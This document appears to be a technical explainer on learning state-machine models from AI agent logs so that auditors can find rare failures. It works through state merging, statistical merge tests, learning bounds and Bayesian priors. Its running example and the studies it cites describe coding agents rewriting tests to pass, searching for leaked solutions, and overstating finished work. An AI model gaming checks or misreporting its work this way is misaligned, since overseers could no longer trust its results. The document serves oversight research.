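# Learning finite-state models of AI agents from their logs, and whether rare failures survive

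## What is a behavioural model of an AI agent, and what would an auditor want from it?

A behavioural model of an AI agent is a compact description of what the agent does, step by step, built from records of its past runs. A finite-state model is a diagram with a limited number of states, labelled arrows between them, and usually a probability on each arrow. Methods for learning such diagrams from examples go back to work on formal languages and computer programs in the 1960s and 1970s. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied them to agents driven by large language models.

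A behavioural model appeals to an auditor because a diagram with twenty states fits on a page, while a deployed agent makes thousands of runs that may each take hundreds of steps. But a learning method produces that diagram from the logs by treating similar situations as the same. A dangerous action that occurs in four runs out of a thousand could easily be missing from the diagram or appear in the wrong place.

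### Agents, traces and alphabets

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) distinguishes two parts of an AI agent, the language model and the harness. The model only takes in text and returns text. The harness, which is ordinary program code around the model, performs the actions. It sends the model the task and the history so far. If the reply requests a tool, such as opening a file or running a command, the harness carries out the request, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. Otherwise, the run ends. A trace is the recorded sequence of actions and results from one run.

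Hardly any two raw log entries are alike, so a learning method can do little with them as they stand. Before learning, the analyst reduces every entry to one label from a small finite set, the alphabet. The rule that does this is the abstraction function. Here is an invented log of a coding agent whose task is to repair a program that reads dates:

| Step | Raw log entry, shortened | Label |
|---|---|---|
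| 1 | opens the date parser and its test file | read |
| 2 | rewrites the parser | edit-code |
| 3 | runs the tests: 2 of 13 fail | fail |
| 4 | changes how the parser handles time zones | edit-code |
| 5 | runs the tests: 2 of 13 fail | fail |
| 6 | adds a branch for leap years | edit-code |
| 7 | runs the tests: 1 of 13 fails | fail |
| 8 | changes the expected date in the test file | edit-tests |
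| 9 | runs the tests: all 13 pass | pass |

The alphabet has five labels, and the learning method receives only the right-hand column. The labels deliberately omit most of what happened, but the choice of labels also determines what any later audit can find. If both kinds of edit had the same label, step 8 would look just like step 6, and no learning method could recover the difference. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, warn of the opposite danger, that a coarse abstraction can admit sequences that correspond to no real execution of the agent.

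### A coding agent that sometimes edits the tests

Suppose the auditor has many traces of this kind, containing 1,000 first test failures. The agent's next edit after a first failure was never to the tests. In 20 of those runs, the tests went on to fail three times in a row. After the third failure, the agent next edited the tests in 4 runs and the code in the other 16.

The counts are invented, but real agents have behaved this way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Some agents rewrote the tests despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. When agents could submit again after seeing which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 33% to 38%. These were 2025 models on deliberately hopeless tasks, so we can infer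 little from the rates about ordinary work. The relevant finding here is that cheating increased with failure.

Gui found a similar order of events in newer models. On hard repair tasks, they typically began with an honest attempt and searched for a leaked solution once that attempt stalled. They rarely searched for one on easy tasks. (Gui's agents could not modify files, so this is evidence about when shortcuts begin, not about test editing.) Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) adds some evidence from inside a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports a pattern of internal activity, which the researchers labelled "desperate", that rose after each failed attempt at an impossible coding task and spiked when the model considered cheating. When the researchers raised this activity artificially, the model cheated more often.

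Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used language models to judge about 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe overselling, where the agent presents its work as more complete or better checked than it is, appeared in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of those from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. In one session from the paper, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the test conversion as done. The invented agent's rate of 4 bad runs per 1,000 first failures falls within that range. Its jump from zero to one in five is much cleaner than anything in these studies, to keep the arithmetic easy.

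### Automata and Markov chains

A finite automaton consists of a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$ of labels, a start state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each state and label, and a set of accepting states $F$. It reads a trace one label at a time and accepts the trace if the last label leaves it in an accepting state. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this for agent logs by making every state accepting and allowing $\delta$ to be undefined for some pairs of state and label. The automaton then rejects a trace only if it reaches a label for which its current state has no transition.

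An automaton's only record of the past is its current state. If it has a single state for "the tests have just failed", it allows the same behaviour after a first failure as after a third. Using a separate state for each consecutive failure lets each one have different outgoing transitions. How the model represents rare failures depends almost entirely on this choice, which the learning method makes, usually without instruction from the auditor.

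A probabilistic automaton adds numbers. Each state $q$ has a probability $p(q,a)$ for every label $a$ and a probability $s(q)$ of stopping there, and these sum to 1. The state and the label together fix the next state. The probability of a whole trace is then a product, which *Learning state machines via efficient hashing of future traces* (2022) writes out in this form:

$$P(a_1 a_2 \dots a_n) = p(q_0,a_1)\cdot p(q_1,a_2)\cdots p(q_{n-1},a_n)\cdot s(q_n)$$

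In the invented log, 20 of 1,000 first failures led to a third, a probability of 0.02. If all 20 runs took the same route, this is the product of the probabilities of the steps in between. The agent then edited the tests in 4 of those 20 runs, a probability of 0.2. If the tests then always pass and the run always stops, the remaining probabilities are 1. The probability of the whole sequence after a first failure is therefore 0.02 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.004, or 4 runs in 1,000, which agrees with the logs.

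A Markov chain is simpler still, because the next state depends only on the present one, with a probability for each step. A probabilistic automaton becomes a Markov chain when you drop the labels and add up the probabilities of arrows that share the same start and end states. A Markov chain can represent history if its states record it. A chain with one state per label does not distinguish a first failure from a third, but adding a state called "third failure in a row" fixes this. Koohestani and colleagues use a Markov chain when every uncertain outcome has a probability. When some outcomes have none, for example because nobody knows how a tool will respond, they use a Markov decision process, which leaves those choices open so that the analyst can ask about the worst case.

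According to Koohestani and colleagues, whether an agent is a finite-state system depends on its memory. If everything that can persist from one step to the next has a fixed size, a finite model can be exact, given a suitable abstraction. If the agent can write files without limit and reread them at will, no general procedure can decide whether such an agent will ever reach a given state. Many coding agents seem to be of this second kind, so a finite model of one is an approximation. It is useful for runs of limited length, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of its labels.

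### What an auditor would ask

Three things, mainly. Can the agent reach a harmful action? After what history? How often?

Koohestani and colleagues put the last of these as a reachability probability, and their example is an agent that books a flight without the user's confirmation. In a Markov chain the calculation is a set of linear equations. Write $h(q)$ for the probability of ever reaching the harmful action from state $q$. Then $h$ is 1 at the harmful state, 0 at any state from which the agent cannot get there, and everywhere else

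$$h(q) = \sum_{q'} P(q,q')\,h(q')$$

where $P(q,q')$ is the probability of stepping from $q$ to $q'$. If the 16 runs that went back to the code never touched the tests later, the coding agent has $h = 0.2$ after a third failure and $h = 0.004$ after a first.

The history is arguably more useful to an auditor than the overall rate, though both numbers describe the same four incidents. An auditor who knows only that 0.4% of these runs go wrong can do little but sample runs and hope to catch the failures. If the auditor also knows that a fifth of runs with a third failure go wrong, they can ask the developer to have the agent stop after the second failure and call a person. A similar approach has worked. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for human attention and leave the loop, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though the option did much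 less for Claude Opus 4.1.

### What logs cannot show

Automata learning can be active or passive. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) explains that active learning needs an oracle, which can answer the learner's queries about the system. Passive learning uses existing traces. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), which describes a software library for both, illustrates the passive case with a car alarm whose design is unknown, so the learner has only its recorded behaviour. State merging is a passive method that shrinks a tree of all the logged traces by joining states with similar continuations.

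An auditor who has only the logs cannot do active learning, but one with access to the agent could do some. For instance, the auditor could restore a run to the moment after its third failure and let it continue fifty times. Each continuation costs money and gives one random answer, so this is slower than querying a car alarm.

Logs contain only what the agent did. Cho and colleagues point out that every run is therefore a positive example, including the failed ones. A run in which the agent rigged the tests is still an example of the agent's behaviour. Logs never contain negative examples, which are sequences known to be ones the agent would not produce.

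In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved a limit on what can be learned from positive examples alone. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the result, using "language" to mean a set of sequences. If a collection includes an endless chain of languages, each containing the one before and something more, and also a language made up of all the sequences in the chain, then no procedure can learn every language in the collection from positive examples. Learning here means settling at some point on the right answer and never leaving it.

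For example, let $L_n$ be the set of traces of an agent that gives up after at most $n$ failures in a row, and $L_\infty$ the set of traces of an agent that never gives up. Suppose a learning procedure receives examples from $L_1$ until it settles on $L_1$, then examples from $L_2$ until it settles on $L_2$, and so on. If it never stops changing its answer, it has failed to learn $L_\infty$, because every example it received also belongs to $L_\infty$. If it stops, it either fails to learn some later language in the series or has settled on $L_\infty$ from examples that also fit a smaller language. A finite automaton can describe each of these languages, so no procedure can learn every finite automaton in this way.

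Johnson's paper is mostly about how people misread Gold's theorem. The theorem concerns classes of languages and does not make any single language unlearnable. It covers every possible learner, so a cleverer one cannot escape it. An auditor can therefore conclude from a missing arrow in a learned model only that nobody has logged that step, not that the step is impossible. Gold's setting also ignores how often each example appears, and frequencies do help. Zero test edits after 1,000 first failures is good evidence that the agent seldom edits the tests at that point, but not proof that it never will.

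Some causes of an agent's behaviour may not appear in the log. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model in some cases cheated more while its written reasoning stayed calm.

### Four senses in which a failure can survive

Suppose a learning method has turned the coding agent's logs into a small model. The four runs in which the agent edited the tests could "survive" in that model in any of four senses.

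1. The trace is accepted: the model can replay the run from start to finish, including the edit to the tests. This is a weak demand. An automaton with one state and a loop for every label accepts this trace, along with every other sequence anyone could write down.
2. The transition is present: an arrow labelled *edit-tests* leaves a state that stands for a failed test run, so a person reading the diagram can see that the one sometimes follows the other. The one-state automaton does not pass, because it has no such state.
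3. The context is kept: the arrow leaves a state that the agent enters only on a third failure in a row. If the learning method has joined that state with the one for first failures, the arrow is still there, but the diagram now allows the agent to edit the tests after a first failure, which it did in none of 1,000 chances.
4. The probability is right: the arrow carries 4/20, or 20%. That figure is itself a rough estimate, since with twenty observations the usual 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%.

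Joining the two states damages the fourth sense more than one might expect. Leaving aside second failures, which would only add to the total, the joined state has 1,020 visits and 4 test edits, a probability of about 0.4%. That is about fifty times too low after a third failure, and too high after a first failure, where the logs contain no test edits. But an auditor who checked only the totals would find nothing wrong, because the joined model predicts four test edits over the 1,020 failures, exactly as many as the logs contain.

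## How does state merging turn logs into a small automaton?

State merging starts with a tree that represents the logged traces exactly, then repeatedly merges pairs of states with similar continuations until no acceptable pair remains. These merges cause both any behavior the final automaton allows beyond the logged traces and any loss of distinctions between logged behaviors.

Finding the smallest automaton that fits the logs is NP-hard, as Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2022) note in *FlexFringe*, so no known method does it in reasonable time on large logs. State merging instead builds a good small automaton greedily. At each step it makes the merge that looks best, and in its basic form it never undoes a merge.

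### Building the prefix tree

Take five short runs of the coding agent, without the opening *read* that they all share:

1. edit-code, pass
2. edit-code, pass
3. edit-code, fail, edit-code, pass
4. edit-code, fail, edit-code, fail, edit-code, pass
5. edit-code, fail, edit-code, fail, edit-code, fail, edit-tests, pass

The prefix tree has one state for every distinct beginning of a trace. Two runs follow the same path as long as their labels match, and each state records the number of runs that pass through it.

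| State | The run so far | Runs | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | 5 | edit-code 5 |
| 1 | first edit | 5 | pass 2, fail 3 |
| 2 | first edit passed | 2 | end 2 |
| 3 | first failure | 3 | edit-code 3 |
| 4 | second edit | 3 | pass 1, fail 2 |
| 5 | second edit passed | 1 | end 1 |
| 6 | second failure | 2 | edit-code 2 |
| 7 | third edit | 2 | pass 1, fail 1 |
| 8 | third edit passed | 1 | end 1 |
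| 9 | third failure | 1 | edit-tests 1 |
| 10 | edit to the tests | 1 | pass 1 |
| 11 | rigged tests passed | 1 | end 1 |

Dividing each count by the number of runs that reach that state gives a probability, such as 3/5 for a failure after the first edit, so the tree is already a probabilistic automaton. It reproduces the frequencies in the logs exactly and gives zero probability to traces that are not in the logs. It is useless as a summary because a tree built from thousands of long runs is nearly as big as the logs.

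### One merge and what it forces

States 0 and 3 look alike because the agent's next step from both was always to edit the code, even though nothing has happened yet at state 0 and the tests have failed once at state 3. If the learner merges state 3 into state 0, the *fail* arrow from state 1, which used to lead to state 3, now leads back to state 0.

The merged state has two *edit-code* arrows, one to state 1 and one to state 4. A state and a label must determine a single next state, so the learner also has to merge state 4 into state 1. Now state 1 has two *pass* arrows and two *fail* arrows, so state 5 has to merge into state 2 and state 6 into state 0. The merging continues down the tree until no state has two arrows with the same label. This process is called determinisation, and *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* calls each step an implied merge.

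Here one chosen merge forces six more. The last of them puts state 9, the third failure, into state 0. State 9 has an *edit-tests* arrow and state 0 has none, so there is nothing further to merge and the learner simply attaches that arrow to state 0. After one more merge, which joins the two remaining end states, the twelve states have become four:

| Merged state | Tree states inside it | Visits | What comes next |
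|---|---|---|---|
| start, or after any failure | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 11 | edit-code 10, edit-tests 1 |
| code edited | 1, 4, 7 | 10 | pass 4, fail 6 |
| tests edited | 10 | 1 | pass 1 |
| finished | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 5 | end 5 |

### Which pairs to try first

An automaton with 12 states has 66 pairs that could be merged, and one with 10,000 states has about 50 million. Most current learners reduce the number of pairs they consider by using the red-blue framework, which Kevin Lang and colleagues introduced in 1998. Red states are the ones that the learner has accepted as distinct states of the final automaton. Blue states are the non-red direct successors of red states. The learner only considers merging a blue state into a red one. If a blue state matches no red state, it turns red and its successors turn blue.

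To run this on the example we need a rule for when two states match. Let it be that the same labels follow both in the logs, looking one step ahead, and let the learner apply it to the chosen pair only and always take the most visited blue state first. Then:

- State 0 starts red and state 1 blue. *Edit-code* follows one, *pass* and *fail* follow the other, so state 1 turns red.
- States 2 and 3 are now blue. State 3 has more visits and matches state 0, so the learner merges them, with the six forced merges described above.
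- State 2, where runs end, matches nothing and turns red. So does state 10, because only *pass* follows it.
- State 11 is the last blue state. It matches state 2, and the learner stops.

The order matters because each merge changes the counts that every later decision uses. The original version of Alergia, a 1994 algorithm discussed below, considered the states nearest the start first. Verwer and Hammerschmidt usually take the most visited state first, since more visits mean more evidence. When logs keep arriving, the algorithm in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* can recover from early mistakes by undoing all of its merges after each batch and retrying them against the larger counts. In the paper's experiments, this helped Alergia a great deal.

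### Loops, and why no logged trace is lost

A prefix tree has no cycles, so it accepts only finitely many traces. Merging a state with one of its ancestors creates a cycle, which lets the automaton accept infinitely many. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) says that state merging generalises this way, by finding repetition in the sample and turning it into loops.

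In the example, the loop runs from the start through *edit-code* and *fail* back to the start. The automaton now accepts a run with fifty failures followed by a pass, though no logged run had more than three. Each extra failure multiplies the run's probability by 6/10 × 10/11, or about 0.55. That seems a sensible guess about an agent that keeps trying.

The other new behaviour is less sensible. The *edit-tests* arrow now leaves the start state, so the automaton gives a probability of 1/11, about 9%, to a run that starts by editing the tests, which none of the five runs did. States 0 and 9 fail the matching rule because different labels follow them, but determinisation merged them as a side effect. Many learners therefore test forced merges too, and reject the whole merge if any of them fails.

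State merging generalises only by creating loops and shared continuations. Suppose an agent can do three things in any order and the logs contain *abc*, *cba*, *bac* and *cab*. A person would guess that *acb* is possible too. Verwer and Hammerschmidt point out that FlexFringe's merging routines cannot infer this. An automaton for parallel work also needs a separate state for every set of steps already done.

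Merging never removes an arrow. If the tree has an arrow labelled $a$ from state $p$ to state $q$, the merged automaton has an arrow labelled $a$ from the state that contains $p$ to the state that contains $q$. So every path through the tree has a matching path through the merged automaton, with the same sequence of labels. Each merge can add traces to the set the automaton accepts but cannot remove any.

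Any method that only merges states therefore guarantees the first sense of survival, that the model accepts the failing trace. It also guarantees perfect replay fitness (the share of a trace's steps that the model can reproduce) on the logs used for learning, so neither result should impress an auditor. The guarantee no longer holds once a tool deletes part of the model. By default, FlexFringe's printed model omits sink states, which are states seen too rarely for the learner to consider.

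### Deciding whether two states match

If the learner merged everything, it would end with a single state that accepts any sequence. The compatibility test prevents this, and the choice of test largely determines the final automaton.

The oldest one in use, k-tails, goes back to a 1972 paper by Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman. It compares the continuations that the logs contain, up to length $k$:

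$$T_k(q)=\{w : |w|\le k \text{ and } \delta(q,w) \text{ exists}\},\qquad \text{merge if } T_k(q)=T_k(q')$$

In the prefix tree, states 0 and 3 have the same continuations up to length four but different ones at length five. After two more failures, the agent goes back to the code in the run from state 0 and edits the tests in the run from state 3. The learner can therefore merge the two states with $k=4$ but not with $k=5$.

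The test ignores counts, so it gives a continuation seen once the same weight as one seen a thousand times, and it treats a missing continuation as a real difference. K-tails therefore assumes that the logs contain everything the agent can do within $k$ steps. This is plausible for a small $k$ and a small alphabet, but almost never true for a large $k$, in which case the learner hardly merges anything. A statistical test can also use $k$ as a depth limit. When *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* combined this limit with Alergia, results stopped improving after $k=3$.

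Alergia, by Rafael Carrasco and Jose Oncina, uses the counts. Write $n_q$ for the number of visits to state $q$ and $\hat p(q,a)$ for the observed share of those visits after which label $a$ came next. The learner may merge $q$ and $q'$ if, for every label $a$ and also for stopping,

$$\left|\hat p(q,a)-\hat p(q',a)\right| < \sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_q}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{q'}}}\right)$$

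The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. The analyst sets $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$ and 1,000 visits to each state, two frequencies must differ by about 0.086 before the test keeps the states apart. At 100 visits each, they must differ by about 0.27. With fewer than eight visits each, the threshold is above 1, which no difference can reach. Rarely visited states therefore nearly always pass the test. Verwer and Hammerschmidt encounter this problem in a demonstration on 20 traces. At the default $\alpha$ of 0.01, their learner returns a single state, so they raise $\alpha$ to 0.95 to get a useful model.

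Alergia assumes that visits to a state are independent draws. If they are, the chance that a comparison wrongly separates two identical states is below $2\alpha$. The chance of wrongly merging two different states has no such bound and depends on how much data each state has. Merging also violates the independence assumption, because a merged state's counts depend on earlier test results. IOAlergia, the version in AALpy, therefore compares the original counts from the prefix tree instead of those in the partially merged model.

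A further weakness is that Alergia tests each forced merge separately. If one merge forces hundreds of others, a few of those tests will fail by bad luck and block a merge that was right. The remaining tests judge the merge as a whole, by how much worse the smaller automaton fits the logs. The measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the automaton $A$ gives to all the traces together:

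$$\ell(A)=\sum_{q,a} C(q,a)\,\ln \hat p(q,a)$$

where $C(q,a)$ is the number of times label $a$ followed state $q$, with stopping treated as one more label. The prefix tree has the best possible fit, and merging can only make it worse or leave it the same. In the example, merging state 3 into state 0 lowers $\ell$ from −6.66 to −10.08, a loss of 3.42. In return the automaton shrinks from 11 arrows to 5. Write $A'$ for the automaton after the merge and $|A|$ for the number of arrows in $A$.

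The likelihood-ratio test uses twice the loss in log-likelihood, $2(\ell(A)-\ell(A'))$, as its statistic. If the states are the same, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $|A|-|A'|$ degrees of freedom. The learner merges the states if the p-value is above $\alpha$. Here the statistic is 6.84 with 6 degrees of freedom, so the p-value is about 0.34 and the learner merges them. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, because the approximation assumes large counts and five traces are too few.

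Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, has no threshold to set. It treats one arrow as worth one unit of log-likelihood, and the learner merges whenever

$$|A|-|A'| > \ell(A)-\ell(A')$$

Six arrows saved against 3.42 lost is a good bargain, so AIC accepts the merge too.

MDI, short for minimal divergence inference, lets the analyst set the price. It measures fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, the average gap per trace between the log-probability in the logs and in the model. With $A_0$ for the prefix tree, the learner merges if

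$$\frac{D(A_0\,\|\,A')-D(A_0\,\|\,A)}{|A|-|A'|}<\alpha$$

The example gives 3.42/5 = 0.68 per trace, or 0.11 per arrow saved. Because the cost is an average per trace, a fixed $\alpha$ does not become stricter as logs accumulate. With AIC or the likelihood-ratio test, a wrong merge looks worse with every new batch of logs, and eventually the learner refuses it. With MDI, a wrong merge that costs little per trace can stay acceptable forever. (A Bayesian learner makes the same trade between fit and size by means of a prior.)

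### Methods that need negative examples

Two well-known merging algorithms are missing from that list because they do not work on ordinary agent logs. RPNI, from 1992, makes any merge that causes no contradiction. In its original form, a contradiction is a state that would have to accept one trace and reject another. Agent logs contain no negative examples, so no merge causes a contradiction and RPNI would join everything into one state.

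Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) uses the same rule to decide which merges are allowed, and adds a score for choosing among them. In AALpy, the score is the number of states that a merge absorbs. A merge that forces many others without a contradiction has passed many checks, so it is probably right. But without negative examples those checks cannot fail, so a high score is not evidence that a merge is right.

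AALpy offers a partial substitute by recording each step as an input and an output, so two different outputs for the same input in the same state also count as a contradiction. This works for a deterministic machine but not for the coding agent, which after a third failure edited the tests in 4 runs and the code in 16. Marking the bad runs as negative examples would not help, because the resulting model would describe an agent that never rigs its tests.

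### What the theory guarantees

Gold's theorem shows that no procedure can learn every finite automaton from positive examples alone. The guarantees for state merging avoid this limit by assuming that the traces are independent random draws from one fixed probabilistic automaton. With enough draws, any given trace that the automaton can produce will appear at about its true frequency, so the absence of a trace is also evidence. This assumption is an idealisation for a real agent, and it stops holding when the developer updates the underlying model.

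Under that assumption, *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) gave a class of algorithms that recover the structure of the smallest automaton behind the traces, with running time that grows only linearly with the sample size. The proof used a simplified algorithm, and *Identification in the limit with probability one of stochastic deterministic finite automata* (de la Higuera and Thollard, 2000) extended the result to Alergia itself and to red-blue orderings. "In the limit" means that the learner reaches the right answer at some point as the logs grow, but an auditor with a finite set of logs cannot tell whether it has done so yet.

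Results of a second type, called PAC for "probably approximately correct", give sample sizes. Clark and Thollard (2004), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, proved the first such result for probabilistic automata with loops. Their bound depends on how distinguishable the states are. Two states are $\mu$-distinguishable if the probability of some continuation to the end of the run differs between them by at least $\mu$. With enough visits, every observed frequency is within $\mu/4$ of the true probability. Two samples from the same state then differ by less than $\mu/2$, and samples from different states differ by more, so a learner that merges states only when their samples differ by less than $\mu/2$ makes no mistakes.

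"Enough visits" means at least

$$\frac{8}{\mu^2}\ln\frac{96\,n|\Sigma|}{\delta'\mu}$$

for an automaton with $n$ states and $|\Sigma|$ labels, where $\delta'$ is a small share of the permitted chance of error. For the coding agent, "edit the tests, pass, stop" has a probability of 0.2 after a third failure and zero after a first, so $\mu$ is 0.2 for that pair. With 20 states, five labels and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 3,800 visits to each state. The logs contain 20 third failures. Halving $\mu$ roughly quadruples the requirement, and accurate probabilities need far more data again. The algorithm sends everything below the threshold to a single "ground node" that stands for all the rare states.

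A cleverer method probably could not avoid the dependence on $\mu$. Clark and Thollard cite a 1994 result by Michael Kearns and colleagues, which uses automata that track whether a secret selection of earlier labels has an odd or even sum and show the answer only in a noisy final label. Every complete continuation is so improbable that no single one noticeably separates the states, and learning such automata efficiently would break a standard cryptographic assumption. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) likewise reports, in its survey of earlier work, that the complexity of learning must grow with the inverse of distinguishability.

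*PAC learning PDFA from data streams* gives a newer bound for its own streaming algorithm. With the same 20 states and five labels, an error tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, one condition in the bound alone requires more than 100 million traces in a single batch. A second condition, which depends on distinguishability, raises this to at least billions. The guarantee still doesn't cover transitions with a probability below 1 in 4,000. Above that threshold, it allows states and transitions with a total probability of up to 5% to be missing. The coding agent's test edits, at 4 per 1,000 first failures, are well below 5%, so the learned automaton could omit them and still meet the guarantee.

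These are worst-case figures, and practical learners need far less. Theorists mainly care whether a bound is polynomial, but a polynomial bound can still be enormous. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) proves a polynomial bound for random automata whose traces carry accept-or-reject labels. In the baseline version, the size of the first batch grows as the number of states to the power 573,722.

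### Current tools and their scores

AALpy and FlexFringe are both open source and use the red-blue framework. AALpy is a Python library that focused on active learning until it gained a general state-merging framework in 2025. The analyst defines an algorithm by writing a function that decides whether two states are compatible and, if needed, another that scores a merge. EDSM can be written this way in a few lines. AALpy separates inputs from outputs, which could suit agent logs, where tool results are the inputs and actions are the outputs. On an ordinary laptop, it has learned automata with over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes.

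FlexFringe is written in C++ and has more settings. It includes all five tests described above, and one option forbids merging states reached by different labels. With a sufficiently permissive test, this option produces a plain Markov chain. Verwer and Hammerschmidt used FlexFringe to learn a model from 4,855 logs of a distributed file system in under a second.

The best comparison of the tests uses data from PAutomaC, a 2012 competition with 48 artificial problems. In each one a hidden model had generated the training traces, and the entrants had to assign probabilities to new ones. The score is the perplexity

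$$2^{-\sum_x P_T(x)\log_2 P_C(x)}$$

where $P_T$ is the true probability of test trace $x$ and $P_C$ the entrant's. Lower is better, and the randomness of the hidden model sets a floor. Verwer and Hammerschmidt later ran FlexFringe on all 48 problems. Five of them show the range:

| Problem | Hidden model | Best possible | Alergia, 1994 | Improved Alergia | Likelihood ratio | MDI | AIC | 2012 winner |
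|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | deterministic | 51.22 | 82.92 | 51.24 | 51.24 | 51.46 | 51.24 | 51.25 |
| 11 | deterministic | 31.81 | 76.53 | 31.84 | 31.85 | 33.56 | 31.84 | 31.85 |
| 13 | deterministic | 62.81 | 65.01 | 64.76 | 64.86 | 62.87 | 62.82 | 62.82 |
| 21 | hidden Markov | 30.52 | 83.40 | 35.25 | 35.47 | 37.31 | 33.52 | 30.57 |
| 34 | nondeterministic | 19.96 | 36.27 | 25.99 | 43.01 | 26.50 | 22.63 | 19.97 |

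The improved Alergia keeps the Hoeffding test from the 1994 version, but it merges the most visited states first, sets aside states with fewer than 25 visits as sinks, and pools rare labels before testing. It comes within 0.1 of the best possible score on 14 of the 16 problems with a deterministic hidden model, while the 1994 version never does. Verwer and Hammerschmidt think bad merges of low-count states are a very likely reason for the old version's poor results. The handling of low counts therefore seems to matter more than the test's formula, at least on these problems. They were surprised that AIC, which takes about 20 lines of code, did best without any tuning.

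Perplexity weights each trace by its true probability, so these scores are a poor guide for an auditor looking for very rare traces. The results are also clearly worse when the hidden model is not deterministic, which may well be the case for an agent whose log labels omit most of what it has seen. On those problems, the 2012 winner, Chihiro Shibata and Ryo Yoshinaka's entry, usually scored better than every merging method in the table. It used Gibbs sampling, a technique from Bayesian statistics, and did not merge states.

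## How does a Bayesian posterior choose among automata?

Most of the compatibility tests for state merging depend on a threshold or price that the analyst picks, and AIC fixes its price at one unit of log-likelihood per arrow. A Bayesian learner works out the price from probabilities. It gives each candidate structure $M$, meaning the states and arrows without their numbers, a prior probability $P(M)$, and then updates on the logs $X$:

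$$P(M\mid X)=\frac{P(M)\,P(X\mid M)}{P(X)}$$

The denominator is the same for every structure, so it cancels when structures are compared. $P(X\mid M)$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the logs under the structure, averaged over its possible transition probabilities. The analyst's choices are now in the priors, and two priors that both look harmless can lead to opposite conclusions about the coding agent.

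Stolcke and Omohundro (1994), in *Best-first Model Merging for Hidden Markov Model Induction*, built a merging algorithm on this formula. It starts with a separate path for every trace, which fits the logs perfectly but has a very low prior. In each round it computes the posterior that would result from merging each pair of states, then makes the merge that gives the highest one. It stops when no merge raises the posterior. Some merges raise it only after related merges follow, so they let the algorithm continue for two to five steps without improvement before stopping. Evaluating every pair is slow on large models, so they usually added a few traces at a time and merged as they went.

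Their models were hidden Markov models, in which one trace can follow several paths, so they had to approximate the marginal likelihood using only the most likely path. In a probabilistic automaton, each trace follows exactly one path, so the calculation is exact.

### Deriving the marginal likelihood

Take one state with $L$ possible next labels. Their probabilities $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$ are unknown, and the logs contain label $i$ after this state $c_i$ times. Given the probabilities, the chance of the logged choices in their order is $\prod_i\theta_i^{c_i}$. The usual prior for a set of probabilities that sum to 1 is the Dirichlet distribution:

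$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{B(\alpha)}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\theta_i^{\alpha_i-1},\qquad B(\alpha)=\frac{\prod_i\Gamma(\alpha_i)}{\Gamma\!\left(\sum_i\alpha_i\right)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions, with $\Gamma(n)=(n-1)!$ for whole numbers, and $B(\alpha)$ makes the total probability 1. Each weight $\alpha_i$ acts like a number of imaginary observations of label $i$. If all the weights are 1, the prior is uniform.

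To average over the unknown probabilities, multiply the two expressions and integrate:

$$P(c)=\frac{1}{B(\alpha)}\int\prod_i\theta_i^{c_i+\alpha_i-1}\,d\theta=\frac{B(\alpha+c)}{B(\alpha)}$$

The last step holds because the integrand is a Dirichlet density with weights $\alpha_i+c_i$, missing only its normalizing constant, so it integrates to $B(\alpha+c)$. This Dirichlet distribution is also the posterior for the probabilities, with mean $(c_i+\alpha_i)/(n+\sum_j\alpha_j)$ after $n$ visits. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses this posterior to put intervals on the reliability of AI agents. The marginal likelihood of a whole automaton is the product of the per-state marginal likelihoods.

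With two labels and a uniform prior, the formula becomes $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$ for $k$ occurrences of one label in $n$ visits.

### The coding agent in bits

The coding agent edited the tests after none of its 1,000 first failures and after 4 of its 20 third failures. This example again leaves out second failures and assumes that the agent can edit only the code or the tests.

| State | Visits | Test edits | Marginal likelihood | Bits |
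|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 1,000 | 0 | 0! × 1000! / 1001! = 1/1,001 | 9.97 |
| Third failure | 20 | 4 | 4! × 16! / 21! = 1/101,745 | 16.63 |
| Both merged | 1,020 | 4 | 4! × 1016! / 1021! ≈ 1/(4.58 × 10¹³) | 45.38 |

The separate states together have a marginal likelihood of 1 in 101,846,745. Dividing this by the merged state's marginal likelihood gives a ratio of about 449,000 in favour of keeping them separate.

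The last column holds $-\log_2$ of each probability, and the same ratio appears there as 45.38 − 9.97 − 16.63 = 18.8 bits. An ideal code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for an event of probability $p$, so these are also file sizes. Taking logarithms of the numerator in Bayes' rule gives

$$-\log_2 P(M)-\log_2 P(X\mid M)$$

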